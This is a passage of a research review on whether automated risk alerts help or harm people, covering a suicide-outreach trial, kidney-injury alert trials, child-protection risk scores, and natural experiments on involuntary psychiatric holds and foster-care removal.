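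In spring 2019, an interim safety check found signs of increased risk among patients offered the programs. An ethics board had barred the researchers from including in these checks anyone who had actively refused a program. Those patients had the lowest risk of all, according to NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory's *SPOT Finds No Reduction in Suicide Risk for At-Risk Adults* (2022). Patients in usual care had no offer to refuse, so the rule removed low-risk people only from the groups that received offers and made the programs look worse than they were. Once the analysts included everyone, the signal fell below the threshold and the trial continued. A company would introduce the same kind of bias if it compared users who engaged with its crisis feature with all its other users.

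In both programs, self-harm was most common among patients who started and then stopped within three months. The investigators suggested, in a passage quoted by National Elf Service, that such limited help may have disappointed some patients and left them "more discouraged". The participation figures are consistent with this explanation. More than a quarter of the patients offered skills training started and stopped within three months, compared with 5% of those offered care management, so any harm from brief, disappointing contact would appear mainly in skills training. But patients were not randomly assigned to quit, and some may have quit because they were already getting worse.

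Simon also blamed the one-way format. He told the NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory that without real-time feedback, a team can't know how a patient is taking its messages, and that it shouldn't keep contacting someone who finds them unhelpful. Patients replacing real therapy with the website looks like an unlikely explanation, because the three groups used other mental health services about equally.

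In an editorial published with the trial, Barbara Stanley and Lisa Dixon of Columbia University argued that the programs' delivery may have failed, rather than the therapies behind them. In a passage quoted in Gratzer's *From the Editor*, they also thought the trial too small, because most people with suicidal thoughts never harm themselves. Its size could explain why the trial found no benefit but not why it found an increase in self-harm, although a trial with few events is more likely to exaggerate any effect it finds. The journal also published a response to letters, *Effect of Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (Simon, Richards and Boggs, 2022).

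SPRC's *Outreach Programs vs. Usual Care for Self-Harm Prevention* points out that all the patients had access to specialist mental health care. The same programs might therefore do more for people who have no other care. The trial is still a serious warning against assuming that a kind message and some self-help material can do no harm, because experienced clinicians designed the programs, people who had attempted suicide helped to write one of them, and the questionnaire picked out people whose risk really was raised.

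### Alerts to hospital doctors

The clearest test of an automated alert comes from kidney medicine. Acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, often causes no symptoms at first, so doctors can miss it. Software can easily detect it from a rise in creatinine, a waste product in the blood. False alarms are rare, so a trial of these alerts mostly measures the effect of correct alerts.

F. Perry Wilson and colleagues ran such a trial in six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island and published it in the *BMJ* in 2021. NephJC (2021), an online journal club for kidney specialists, describes it in detail. The software randomized 6,030 patients with kidney injury. For about half of them, a warning popped up when a doctor or anyone else who could order treatment opened the patient's chart. For the others, the software logged the alert without displaying it. Ethics boards waived consent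 because they thought the alert unlikely to affect patients' welfare, according to *Non-linear association between AKI alert detection rate by physicians and medical costs*, a later analysis of the trial's data.

Doctors responded to the alerts. They recorded the diagnosis for 70% of patients with alerts and 63% of those without, and ordered intravenous fluids somewhat more often for patients with alerts. But patients with alerts did no better than the others. Within 14 days, 21.3% of them had died, needed dialysis or developed worse kidney injury, compared with 20.9% of those without alerts.

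The effect on deaths, however, differed between hospitals. In the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients with pop-up alerts died within 14 days (59 people), compared with 8.6% of those without (33 people). In the four teaching hospitals, slightly fewer patients died with alerts than without. If the difference in the non-teaching hospitals was real and of that size, at least 7% of the patients with alerts there died because of them.

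If the alerts had no effect in those hospitals, a gap this large would arise by chance only about three times in a thousand. That figure is reliable only if nobody chose the comparison after looking at the data, and a trial with enough subgroups will usually contain a striking one. The same test, with all six hospitals considered separately, gave a borderline result (p = 0.05). The investigators treated the finding as a hypothesis for others to test. They looked for a mechanism, but extra fluids, changes in medication, specialist consultations and fatigue from too many alerts did not explain the deaths.

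However, the team had added a test for differences between hospitals to its protocol before the alerts went live at the hospitals where more patients later died. Adjusting for how ill the patients were did not remove the gap. An unusually low death rate in the comparison group does not explain it either, since that group's rate was close to each hospital's rate in the two years before the trial. The finding is strong enough that another trial is needed, but it does not establish that alerts cause deaths.

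*A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023) reports the next trial, which covered 5,060 patients in four hospitals who had kidney injury and were taking at least one of three kinds of drug that may damage the kidneys. This time the alert prompted doctors to stop particular drugs. They stopped at least one within a day for 61.1% of patients with alerts and 55.9% of those without. The combined outcome of death, dialysis or worsening injury occurred in 23.1% of patients with alerts and 25.3% of those without, but chance could explain the difference (p = 0.09). The excess of deaths did not reappear in the trial as a whole, with 10.0% of patients dying in the alert group and 11.2% in the other. The effect on the combined outcome again varied between hospitals.

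This trial also had a striking subgroup result. Among patients taking proton pump inhibitors, common drugs for stomach acid, 27% of those with alerts had the combined outcome, against 31% of those without. Wilson and colleagues estimated that stopping the drug accounted for only about a tenth of this benefit. Anyone who dismisses the deaths in the non-teaching hospitals as a fluke has as much reason to doubt this benefit.

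In other research too, alerts seem to change care more easily than they improve patients' outcomes. In *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) randomized 2,208 patients and found that an alert combined with a package of recommended care changed what doctors did but did not improve patients' outcomes. In *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024) pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients. With alerts, kidney injury worsened less often and patients received more dialysis, but no fewer died.

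### Risk scores for child-protection workers

The best results for an automated signal come from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports an experiment covering 4,681 children in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate, and chose about 30% of the reports. For a random half of households, the team could look up a score, similar to Allegheny County's, that predicted each child's chance of entering foster care within two years. For the others, the screen showed no score. Households that were reported again stayed in the same group.

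The researchers measured outcomes with statewide hospital records, which neither the workers nor the score's developers had used. In the February 2026 version, children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer hospital visits for injuries. An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The number of investigations stayed about the same, so the gain seems to have come from investigating different families.

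Workers looked up the score in at least 73% of cases but did not simply follow it. Children with high scores were no more likely to be investigated than before, but investigations shifted toward children who were being harmed and away from those in better health. The score summarized a family's history and did not include the new allegation. Grimon and Mills concluded from the teams' notes that this summary freed workers to consider what had changed in the family. They also estimate that decisions based on the score alone would have been worse, but this estimate rests on modeling because testing a group without human judgment was neither legal nor practical.

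The workers may have considered which child an investigation would help, while the score predicted only which child was at risk, and these can be different children. The same distinction applies to kidney alerts. *For Whom the Bell Tolls* describes an attempt to predict, by reanalyzing an early trial, which patients would benefit from an alert rather than which were sickest. Those predicted to benefit were older patients, women and people whose creatinine was initially low.

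The evidence for fewer injuries is promising but not yet firm. The January 2025 version estimated a 29 percent reduction, and the estimate has since shrunk by more than a quarter. The researchers chose the six kinds of hospital visit in advance, but not the index that combines them, and the result on that index is barely statistically significant. Hospital records also omit any effects of an investigation on a family that doctors don't see. Workers investigated families in both groups, so the experiment tests the effect of adding a score to workers' decisions, not whether an investigation leaves a family better off than no investigation.

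When workers in the experiment didn't have the score, they investigated Black children far more often than other children with similar risks. With the score, they investigated low-scoring Black children about as often as other low-scoring children, with no detectable increase in harm. But the sample included only about 170 Black children, too few to rule out a moderate one.

In a second trial, *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) randomized 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. Seeing the risk score led to more foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and to fewer later reports of maltreatment. The drop may mean less maltreatment, but some of it may just reflect the removals, since a child in foster care can't be mistreated at home. The number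 of reports also doesn't show how the children fared after leaving home.

### Harms that trials miss

Even very large trials provide little evidence about deaths by suicide. Simon and colleagues recorded 45 suicides among 18,644 people who had reported frequent suicidal thoughts. At that rate, a trial would need roughly 150,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of a program that cut suicides by a fifth. A trial among ordinary chatbot users would need far more, because suicide is much rarer among them. Trials therefore mostly count nonfatal self-harm, which an intervention may affect differently from suicide.

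A platform could reach that many people with a helpline message, which is also the easiest intervention to randomize, but it would have difficulty finding out what happened to them afterwards. A platform can count how many people tap the helpline number, while the health systems in Simon's trial could look up hospital and death records. In that trial, skills training attracted more people than care management but had the worse outcome, so it would have looked like the better intervention if only sign-ups had been counted.

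Trials also don't measure effects on people who never enter them. Everyone in Simon's trial had already reported frequent suicidal thoughts on a form. If patients learned that an honest answer brings a series of unrequested messages, some might answer less honestly. This would affect future patients in every group alike, so comparing the groups would not reveal it. To measure it, researchers would have to randomize whole clinics or schools and track how many people disclose suicidal thoughts.

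Police responses are the hardest to test and are almost never randomized. American rules on federally funded research let researchers randomize people before asking for consent only if doing so adds no more than minimal risk. Simon and colleagues add that people must remain free to refuse what they are offered, but someone who opens the door to two officers is not free to refuse. Researchers could more easily randomize whether the police or a mental health worker responds, since everybody would still get a visit. Such a trial would show which kind of visit is better, but not whether either is better than no visit.

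## Natural experiments on involuntary psychiatric hospitalization

A suicide alert can end with a person locked in a psychiatric ward, so the alert's value depends partly on how being held there affects them. American hospitals hold people against their will about 1.2 million times a year, by the best available estimate, but researchers have almost never studied this with randomized trials. *Taking an Evidence-Based Approach to Involuntary Psychiatric Hospitalization* describes one such trial from 2008, which assigned 393 Californians who met the legal criteria for involuntary hospitalization to either a locked ward or an unlocked crisis house. Those in the unlocked house were more satisfied, and several of their symptoms improved more. But most participants missed some of the follow-up interviews, and the trial did not measure self-harm or include an untreated group.

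### Why suicides after discharge prove little

Many studies have found that suicide is especially common just after people leave a psychiatric hospital. This alone doesn't show whether hospital stays raise or lower the risk, because doctors try to admit the people most likely to kill themselves. As an invented example, suppose 4% of the patients a hospital admits would have died by suicide without a stay, 3% die by suicide after one, and 1% of the people it turns away die by suicide. The hospital has prevented a quarter of the suicides among those it admitted, yet its former patients die by suicide at three times the rate of the people it turned away.

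Other outcomes have the same problem. Psychiatric News' *Patients Treated Involuntarily Following Onset of Psychosis or Mania Have Lower Functioning* (2026) reports worse functioning five years later, but these patients may have been more ill to begin with. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a fifth of the people whom doctors evaluated for involuntary hospitalization died within five years. Allegheny County DHS's *Analysis of Allegheny County’s Involuntary Hospitalization (302) Program* (2023) presented such outcomes as a bleak picture and left the question of cause to a later study. (DHS is the county's Department of Human Services.)

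Researchers can adjust for recorded differences such as age and diagnosis. But doctors also react to things nobody records, like the way a patient answers a question about a gun at home.

### Using disagreement between doctors

The later study relied on the fact that doctors disagree. Suppose that chance sends 1,000 patients to a strict doctor, who hospitalizes 93% of them, and another 1,000 to a lenient doctor, who hospitalizes 64%. The two groups start out alike. Patients whom both doctors would hospitalize, or both would release, fare equally well in either group on average. So any difference in deaths must come from the 29% whom only the strict doctor would hospitalize. These are the judgment-call cases. If the strict doctor's group has three more deaths, the effect on those 290 patients is 3/290, or about one percentage point. In general,

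effect on judgment-call patients = difference in outcome rate ÷ difference in hospitalization rate.

Nobody can say which patients the 290 are, since each patient sees only one doctor.

Economists call this a leniency design, or a judge design, because many of the early studies used judges. *Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2025) sets out what it requires. Among patients who arrive at the same place and time, chance must determine who sees which doctor. Doctors must also affect the outcome only by deciding whether to hospitalize. If lenient doctors also give better advice, the estimated effect of hospitalization will include the effect of the strict doctors' worse advice.

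The design also needs doctors to rank patients in roughly the same order, so that a strict doctor hospitalizes nearly everyone a lenient one would, and some others. If the lenient doctor also hospitalizes people whom the strict one would release, the effect on those people enters the subtraction with the wrong sign, and a benefit to them looks like harm to the rest. Coulibaly, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design*, tested the design's assumptions on court data from an earlier study and rejected them for robbery, drug selling and drug possession.

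### The Allegheny County study

*A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) applied the design to Allegheny County, where Welle is the human services department's chief data scientist. The process usually starts when a relative or neighbor calls a hotline and a county official decides whether the person needs an evaluation. Police officers and doctors can skip that step. The police bring the person to an emergency department, where a physician has two hours to examine them and can then order a hold of up to five days. A longer stay requires a court's approval. Physicians take the most urgent case on the list whenever they become free, so which physician a patient gets is largely luck.

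The analysis covers 16,630 adults under 65 whom 424 physicians evaluated for the first time between June 2014 and the end of 2023. It excludes repeat patients because hospitals try to give them the same doctor again, and it excludes children and older people because their families have more say. It compares patients only with others who came to the same hospital in the same month and at the same time of day. The physicians hospitalized 78% of these patients, and about 43% of the patients were judgment-call cases.

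Within three months of the decision, an estimated 3.3% of judgment-call patients would be charged with a violent crime if released, and 1.1% would die by suicide or overdose. Hospitalization raised these rates to 5.9% and 2.1%. The table shows the increases in percentage points, with approximate 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Time since evaluation | Violent-crime charge | Death by suicide or overdose |
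|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.6 (0.4 to 4.8) | 1.0 (0.2 to 1.8) |
| 6 months | 2.5 (−0.2 to 5.2) | 1.5 (0.1 to 2.9) |
| 12 months | 3.3 (0.4 to 6.2) | 2.4 (0.4 to 4.4) |

(Two sentences in the paper attribute increases as large as those at three months to a doctor who is just 10 percentage points readier to hospitalize. The paper's own results imply about a tenth of that.)

The estimated gap in deaths grew over the year, so hospitalization doesn't seem to have merely hastened deaths that would have happened a few months later. But the intervals are wide, and the three-month result is consistent with anything from a small increase in deaths to a near tripling. The outcomes are also imperfect measures of danger, since many overdoses are accidents and a criminal charge doesn't prove violence.

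The result for deaths is less certain than the one for violent crime. Researchers estimate how strict a doctor is from that doctor's other patients, but a patient's own case can still affect the estimate when the analysis adjusts for many groups, such as the 1,834 combinations of hospital and shift here. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues recommend an estimator called UJIVE that prevents this. When Emanuel and colleagues tried it, the increase in violent-crime charges was 2.3 points, close to the earlier estimate, but the increase in deaths fell to 0.6 points and was not statistically significant. The main figure for deaths also seems to leave out people who already faced criminal charges. With every death counted, the increase was 0.7 points, again not statistically significant. In other checks, it was as high as 1.6 points. Nearly all of the checks suggest harm, but the paper's statement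 that hospitalization "nearly doubles" the risk of death is more precise than the evidence allows.

### Why a hospital stay might do harm

Losing work is one possible explanation. People can rarely call their employer before a hold, and many jobs treat several days of unexplained absence as quitting. In the quarter after the evaluation, hospitalization cut judgment-call patients' earnings by an estimated $1,128. Emanuel and colleagues describe this as a 19% drop, but they compare it with the previous earnings of people who had jobs. By their estimate, judgment-call patients who were free to go home earned only $1,253 on average that quarter, so hospitalization would have cut their pay by nine-tenths. A loss that large is hard to believe when most holds last less than three weeks, so although hospitalization plausibly reduces earnings, the true effect is probably smaller.

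Lost earnings also can't be the whole explanation. People whose holds ended within five days had no significant loss of earnings, yet deaths seemed to rise in that group too.

Losing a home is another possible explanation. Relatives may refuse to take the patient back, or the patient may not want to return to the person whose call led to the hospitalization. Among people who had not used a homeless shelter in the previous year, hospitalization raised shelter use in the first month by 1.5 percentage points from a base of 1.2%, though the evidence for this is weak.

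A hospital stay may also lower a drug user's tolerance, so their previous dose becomes fatal. Emanuel and colleagues thought this unlikely to be the main cause, because the excess deaths built up over months instead of clustering right after release, and because deaths also rose among people with no diagnosed drug problem.

Patients on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, did not use more outpatient treatment after a hospital stay, although a stay might be expected to connect them with later care. In Aftab's *Q&A with Pim Welle on the New York Fed Staff Report*, Welle pointed to signs that patients refilled fewer antipsychotic prescriptions afterwards, but the sample was too small to be sure.

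### The dispute over the findings

The writer Freddie deBoer, who credits forced treatment with saving his own life, demanded a retraction. His main argument in *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky* was that the hospitalized patients were sicker, which is true. Among patients with available records, 45% of those hospitalized had a serious mental illness, compared with 29% of those released. That difference would make a simple comparison of the two groups misleading, as Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy themselves point out in *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) for “A Danger to Self and Others”*. But the study compares strict doctors' patients with lenient doctors' patients, and those groups should be equally sick if chance determined which doctor each patient saw.

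deBoer also objected that everyone in the study was there because somebody had reported them as dangerous, and that selecting people this way can create false correlations. Welle called this "a complete red herring". He is right, because the selection happened before the patients met a doctor and so affected strict and lenient doctors' patients alike. It limits whom the results apply to, but it doesn't bias the comparison.

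A better question is whether chance really assigned the doctors. deBoer imagined doctors timing their lunch breaks to avoid certain patients. A commenter on his post who works in another emergency department wrote that doctors there choose their patients, and that some ask for psychiatric cases while others avoid them. In Allegheny, patients' recorded characteristics strongly predicted whether they would be hospitalized but, taken together, did not predict how strict their doctor was (p = 0.25). A previous violent-crime charge was mildly related to the doctor's strictness. That could easily be chance, given a dozen or so characteristics, and the analysis adjusts for previous charges. It is still awkward because violent-crime charges are also an outcome.

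deBoer is on firmest ground when he says that doctors do more than decide on hospitalization. Emanuel and colleagues reply that other doctors treat patients on the ward, and that a strict emergency doctor's patients were no likelier to have their stay extended. This covers the patients who were admitted. For someone who goes home, the emergency doctor may be the only one who talks to them about the crisis and tells them where to get help. If lenient doctors do this better, some of the apparent harm of hospitalization is really the benefit of a better conversation. Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge that no data can rule this out.

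deBoer's example of doctors ordering patients differently is one doctor who worries more about suicidal thoughts and another who worries more about aggression. Such doctors surely exist, but the study needs only the weaker condition that stricter doctors are, on average, more likely to hospitalize any given patient. Welle said that doctors' tendencies to hospitalize in different groups of patients were highly correlated. The published correlations are only about 0.2 to 0.4, partly because most doctors saw too few patients for a precise estimate. More reassuringly, the effects were at least as large when the researchers measured strictness separately for patients with and without a reported suicide attempt.

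deBoer also warned that the outcomes were rare. Welle answered that a sample too small to detect an effect would not have given a significant result. That isn't a full answer, because when events are few, the results that do reach significance tend to exaggerate. About 0.4% of released patients died by suicide or overdose within three months, which is only about 15 people. The baseline of 1.1% for judgment-call patients is a statistical estimate rather than a count, and such estimates can be rough. The same method puts the share of released judgment-call patients who died of natural causes within six months slightly below zero.

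A reader of *A Danger to Self and Others* (2025), the same researchers' summary in Liberty Street Economics, pointed out that charges for crimes of all kinds did not rise significantly. The researchers agreed and said they had focused on violence because the law does. Any distortion from arrests of released patients would have made hospitalization look better. When patients referred by police were excluded, the estimated increase in violent-crime charges was larger, at 4.6 points.

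deBoer's own recovery is compatible with the study. If 2.1% of judgment-call patients die with hospitalization and 1.1% without it, then hospitalization kills between 1.0% and 2.1% of them and saves between none and 1.1%. At the upper end of those ranges, it saves about one patient for every two it kills. deBoer also lists murders by people whom nobody had hospitalized in time. Such cases show what failing to act can cost, but not how often a doctor would have to hospitalize someone to prevent one.

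The psychiatrist Awais Aftab found the results hard to believe at first but accepted them after examining the methods. In *Groundbreaking Analysis Upends Our Understanding of Psychiatric Holds*, he concluded that it is better to discharge a patient when clinicians would reasonably disagree about a hold. He blamed liability for the habit of holding such patients. A doctor can be sued if a released patient dies, but faces no penalty if a patient loses their job because of a hold and dies three months later.

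His rule is reasonable for Allegheny but may not suit other places. In 2012 a man whom doctors had previously hospitalized against his will opened fire at a Pittsburgh psychiatric hospital, killing two people, according to Emanuel and colleagues. The shooting may have made local doctors more cautious. Where doctors hospitalize far fewer than 78% of the people they evaluate, the patients they disagree about are probably sicker, and hospitalization might help them. Doctors also can't easily tell what their colleagues would do. One doctor told Welle that he rarely felt certain after an examination.

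### No replication yet

No other team appears to have replicated the study as of December 2026, and the July 2025 version seems to be the latest. Researchers could repeat it in few places. Welle told Aftab that no other county in Pennsylvania keeps digital records of its commitments. Procedures also differ between states. North Carolina requires two physicians to agree, while in Florida a police officer can start a 72-hour hold.

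An older natural experiment is more favorable to holds. In Virginia, weekends and holidays delayed some patients' commitment hearings, so their detention beforehand varied from about 24 to 96 hours. Among 500 Medicaid patients, longer detention was associated with less hospitalization after the hearing, possibly because the extra days gave people time to recover. Everyone in the study was detained, so it compares longer holds with shorter ones, and it doesn't cover suicide or violence. Both this result and the Allegheny result could be right, since the Allegheny result is about whether to hold someone at all.

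In response to the findings, Allegheny County DHS (2025) acknowledged that the system "does not always produce the outcomes we intend" and called for new models of care. One of these is also compulsory. Allegheny County's *Assisted Outpatient Treatment* describes court-ordered care outside hospital, available since January 2026, for people who are not yet dangerous. In Public Source's *Allegheny County greenlights assisted outpatient treatment*, the department's director, Erin Dalton, judged that doing nothing was riskier than trying it. The hospital study can't show whether she is right, because it tested neither outpatient orders nor people below the threshold for a hold.

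### From the ward back to the alert

An automated alert can increase the number of people doctors evaluate, but the main Allegheny result concerns only what happens after the evaluation. Patients who went home had also been taken to an emergency department, often by police, so any harm from that experience affected both groups and cancels out in the comparison.

Emanuel and colleagues tried to measure the effect of the evaluation by comparing the county officials who answer the hotline, whose approval rates ranged from 73% to 95% of calls. They estimated that an evaluation raised the death rate by 0.6 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a decrease of about 2.3 points to an increase of about 3.5. The designer of an alert would want this figure most, but it is too imprecise to show whether evaluations increase or reduce deaths.

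The effect of an alert also depends on the clear-cut cases, which the study could not cover. Suppose an alert system sends 1,000 people just like Allegheny's patients to be evaluated, and everyone the doctors release is a judgment-call case. The doctors would then hospitalize about 210 judgment-call patients and 570 clear-cut ones. At one extra death per hundred, hospitalization would cause about two deaths among the judgment-call patients. Lowering the death rate among the clear-cut patients by just 0.4 percentage points would offset those deaths, but nobody knows whether hospitalization does that.

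People flagged by software may be quite different from these patients, who had already alarmed a relative, a police officer or a doctor. Half of the patients had reportedly attempted suicide. Someone whose only warning sign is a message to a chatbot may be in less danger and have more to lose from a hold, or may be in great danger with nobody around to notice and have more to gain. The study also excluded everyone under 18, so its findings can't be applied directly to children sent to hospital because of school alerts.

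For adults in Allegheny, the findings are a good reason not to count every hospital admission that follows an alert as a success. A designer can't use them to decide which admissions to avoid. Emanuel and colleagues checked whether the effect of hospitalization differed between patients at high and low predicted risk, but the results were too noisy to be useful.

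## Natural experiments on child removal and laws that require reporting

Economists compared strict and lenient child-protection investigators years before Emanuel and colleagues compared strict and lenient doctors in Allegheny County. Taking children from their homes when the decision was a judgment call seemed to do serious harm in Illinois but a great deal of good in Michigan.

### From referral to removal

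Staff at an agency's hotline either screen out a referral or send it to an investigator. The investigator visits the family, decides whether the evidence supports the allegation and can recommend foster care, though a judge normally makes the final decision. Children in foster care live with relatives, with another family or in a group home.

American child welfare agencies have become more selective about which referrals they respond to, accepting 57.6% in 2017 and 47.1% in 2024, by Child Welfare Monitor's calculations. Among the children who received a response in 2024, investigators confirmed abuse or neglect for 15.8% and did not confirm it for 56.2%. Another 13.9% received an "alternative response", in which a worker offers help without ruling on the allegation, and 11.8% were not the subject of any allegation. Most confirmed cases (65.4%, by CWLA's figures) involve neglect rather than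 violence.

Few child welfare investigations lead to foster care. By age 18, 37% of American children have been involved in an investigation and 5% have spent time in foster care, according to NBER's *Racial Disparities in Foster Care Placement*.

The share of reports that investigators confirm is a poor estimate of a hotline's positive predictive value, because not every unconfirmed report is a false alarm. Child Welfare Monitor, a blog whose author favors stronger intervention, cites research in which an unconfirmed report predicted later reports almost as well as a confirmed one. Confirmation also depends on local rules. Maine confirms 15.4 victims per 1,000 children and New Jersey 1.2, but Maine is unlikely to have thirteen times as much abuse. New York recently raised its standard of evidence, and Texas narrowed its definition of neglect. Finkelhor, Saito and Jones (2026) note that confirmed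 cases have fallen over time while reports have risen, which could mean less abuse or stricter standards.

### Removal in Illinois

In *Child Protection and Child Outcomes*, Doyle (2007) studied school-age children in Illinois whose families had received public assistance. Teams assigned each new case to the next investigator on a list, mainly to share out the work. Some investigators removed children far more readily than others, but a child's recorded characteristics did not predict which kind of investigator the family got (p = 0.75).

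Children whose removal was a judgment call seemed to do worse if they were removed. In Cook County, which includes Chicago, removal raised the share who came before the juvenile court by an estimated 35 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 62. The rate among all investigated children was 17%. Removal also seemed to make girls more likely to give birth as teenagers, though that estimate was not statistically significant. It cut average earnings in early adulthood by an estimated $1,296 a quarter. The average young person in the study earned only $1,044 a quarter, so the estimate probably exaggerates the true effect.

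Doyle (2008), in *Child Protection and Adult Crime*, followed 23,254 children investigated outside Cook County between 1990 and 2003, and counted their adult arrests from 2000 to 2005. The method turns small differences into large estimates. Near the lenient end of the range of investigators, 14% of children entered foster care and 25% were later arrested. Near the strict end, the figures were 21% and 28%. Dividing the 3-point difference in arrests by the 7-point difference in removals gives an estimated increase of 43 percentage points in the arrest rate among children whose removal depended on the investigator. If the difference in arrests had been one point smaller, the estimate would have been 29 points.

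Doyle's main estimate, which uses the whole range of investigators, was an increase of 39 points (interval about 3 to 75). A second statistical method gave 22 points (about 0 to 43). Both estimates suggest harm, but its size is very uncertain. A later paper, *Causal effects of foster care* (2013), also linked removal to more emergency health care.

### Removal in Michigan and Rhode Island

In *Is There a Foster Care-to-Prison Pipeline?*, Baron and Gross (2022) made the same kind of comparison using nearly 120,000 Michigan investigations between 2008 and 2016, and found the opposite. Among children whose removal was a judgment call and who stayed at home, an estimated 37% were arrested as adults by age 19. Removal lowered the arrest rate by 25 percentage points, the conviction rate by 28 and the incarceration rate by 21.

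In *Temporary Stays and Persistent Gains*, an earlier study of more than 200,000 Michigan investigations, Gross and Baron (2021) estimated that removal cut the share of children who were later reported as victims again from 25.5% to about 12% and raised math scores by 0.36 standard deviations.

Most of these gains appeared only after the children had gone home. Children whose removal was a judgment call spent about 18 months in foster care, and 83% of those who left it returned to their parents. While the children were away, their parents could get free help such as drug treatment or parenting classes, and a judge had to agree that the home was safe before they returned. Adults whose children had been removed were less likely to face a new allegation years later. According to the abstract of a later version of *Is There a Foster Care-To-Prison Pipeline?*, the parents also had less contact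 with the criminal justice system.

Services alone probably don't explain the improvement, because many families who kept their children also received services. When Baron and Gross separated the effects of services and removal, they found that services without removal had little measurable effect. They suggest that parents may try harder when they have to win back custody, or may benefit from time to deal with their own problems. This is plausible, but the data don't show what the parents did differently.

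Even if the Michigan estimates are exactly right, removal may have harmed some children. In judgment-call cases, about 12% of the children who were removed were arrested, compared with 37% of those who stayed at home. Those rates mean that removal prevented an arrest for between 25% and 37% of the removed children and caused one for between 0% and 12%. Court and school records also don't show how children experience being separated from their parents for a year and a half.

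Some of the Michigan estimates look rough, too. Among children whose removal was a judgment call and who stayed at home, the implied conviction rate is 53% for those investigated at ages 6 to 11 but only 14% for those investigated at ages 12 to 16. So large a gap is hard to explain. Nearly all of the measured reduction in convictions comes from the younger group and from boys, so its size depends heavily on these baseline rates.

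Bald, Chyn and colleagues (2021), in *The Causal Impact of Removing Children from Abusive and Neglectful Homes*, studied investigations in Rhode Island from 2000 to 2015 and found effects that seemed to differ between girls and boys. For girls under six, removal raised later test scores by 1.37 standard deviations and made repeating a grade 43 percentage points less likely. For boys under six, and for older children of either sex, they detected no effect, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out large benefits or harms. The test-score gain for girls is far larger than the 0.81 standard deviations they cite for girls in the Perry Preschool program, an early-education experiment, so it too is probably an overestimate.

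Gross and Baron criticized an earlier version of the Rhode Island study for including only confirmed cases. The investigator who decides on removal also decides whether to confirm the allegation, so a strict investigator's confirmed cases may differ from a lenient one's even if investigators are assigned at random. When Gross and Baron restricted their own data to confirmed cases, their estimates shrank considerably. Rhode Island deletes its older unconfirmed records, so Bald and colleagues could check only the more recent ones. In those, investigators who removed more children were not significantly more or less likely to dismiss allegations, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out the problem in earlier years.

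| | Illinois | Michigan | Rhode Island |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of investigations | 1990–2003 | 2008–2016 | 2000–2015 |
| Age when investigated | 4–16 | 6–16 | Under 6 |
| Main result for judgment-call children | Adult arrests up 22 to 39 points | Arrests by age 19 down 25 points | Girls' test scores up 1.37 standard deviations, no detectable effect for boys |

(The Illinois column gives the ages and years for the study of adult crime.)

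### Why the states disagree

Chance can't easily explain the whole disagreement, since Gross and Baron could statistically reject harms in Michigan as large as those in Illinois. Baron and Gross think the most likely explanation is that foster care differed between the two states. In 1998, the median stay was 36 months in Illinois and 13 in Michigan. About 45% of foster children in Illinois had lived in three or more places while in care, compared with 24% in Michigan. If removal helps mainly by giving parents a chance to recover before the child comes home, a long stay with several moves would lose much of the benefit.

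They also point to the different periods. From 1997, federal law generally required states to end parents' rights once a child had spent 15 of the previous 22 months in care. Agencies later placed more children with relatives and fewer in group homes. But by 2015 the median stay was still 35 months in Illinois and had risen to 17 months in Michigan. Children in both states also moved more often than before. Length of stay and number of moves differed more between the two states than between the two periods.

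The children may have differed as well. Illinois investigators removed about 16% of the children in Doyle's study of adult crime, while Michigan's removed about 2% of the children they investigated. If Illinois was removing children from safer homes, those children had less to gain. But each state placed about 3 in every 1,000 of its children in foster care, so Michigan may simply have investigated more families with minor problems. Within each state, the results suggest that the effect of removal depends on conditions at home. In Illinois, the increases in delinquency and teen births were concentrated among children whose recorded characteristics made removal less likely. In Michigan, the benefit was largest where the abuse was probably most serious and was not statistically significant where it was probably mildest.

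Age could explain part of the difference too. The increase in delinquency in Cook County came mostly from children investigated at ages 10 to 15, while the gains in Michigan and Rhode Island came mostly from younger children. But Doyle found a similar effect on adult arrests for children under and over 10, so age is unlikely to be the main explanation.

The evidence from Michigan probably applies better to recent American practice, since placements there were closer to the national average in length and stability. It doesn't justify removing more children everywhere, because an agency that keeps children in care for three years would need evidence about stays of that length.

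The studies from all three states have two gaps that matter for automated alerts. They exclude sexual abuse cases because agencies often assign those to specialists instead of the next investigator on the list. The results therefore don't cover many of the cases that platforms report. The studies also compare removal with an investigation that leaves the child at home, so they don't measure harm from the investigation itself, and the hospital study's main result has the same limit.

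### Errors and racial disparity

Doyle and Baron, whose studies had reached opposite conclusions about removal, later worked together to study whether agencies treat Black and white children differently when the danger at home is the same (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2023, *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems*). Nobody can observe what would have happened at home to a child who was removed. But lenient investigators leave nearly all children at home, so the rate of later abuse in their cases is close to the risk for all children. The researchers used differences between investigators to estimate that risk separately for Black and white children.

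In a study of more than 200,000 allegations, a call about a Black child was 55% more likely to lead to foster care than a call about a white child with the same potential for future maltreatment. Hotline staff accounted for up to 19% of this gap and investigators for the rest. The gap was concentrated among children at risk of further maltreatment, so part of it may reflect agencies wrongly leaving white children in danger.

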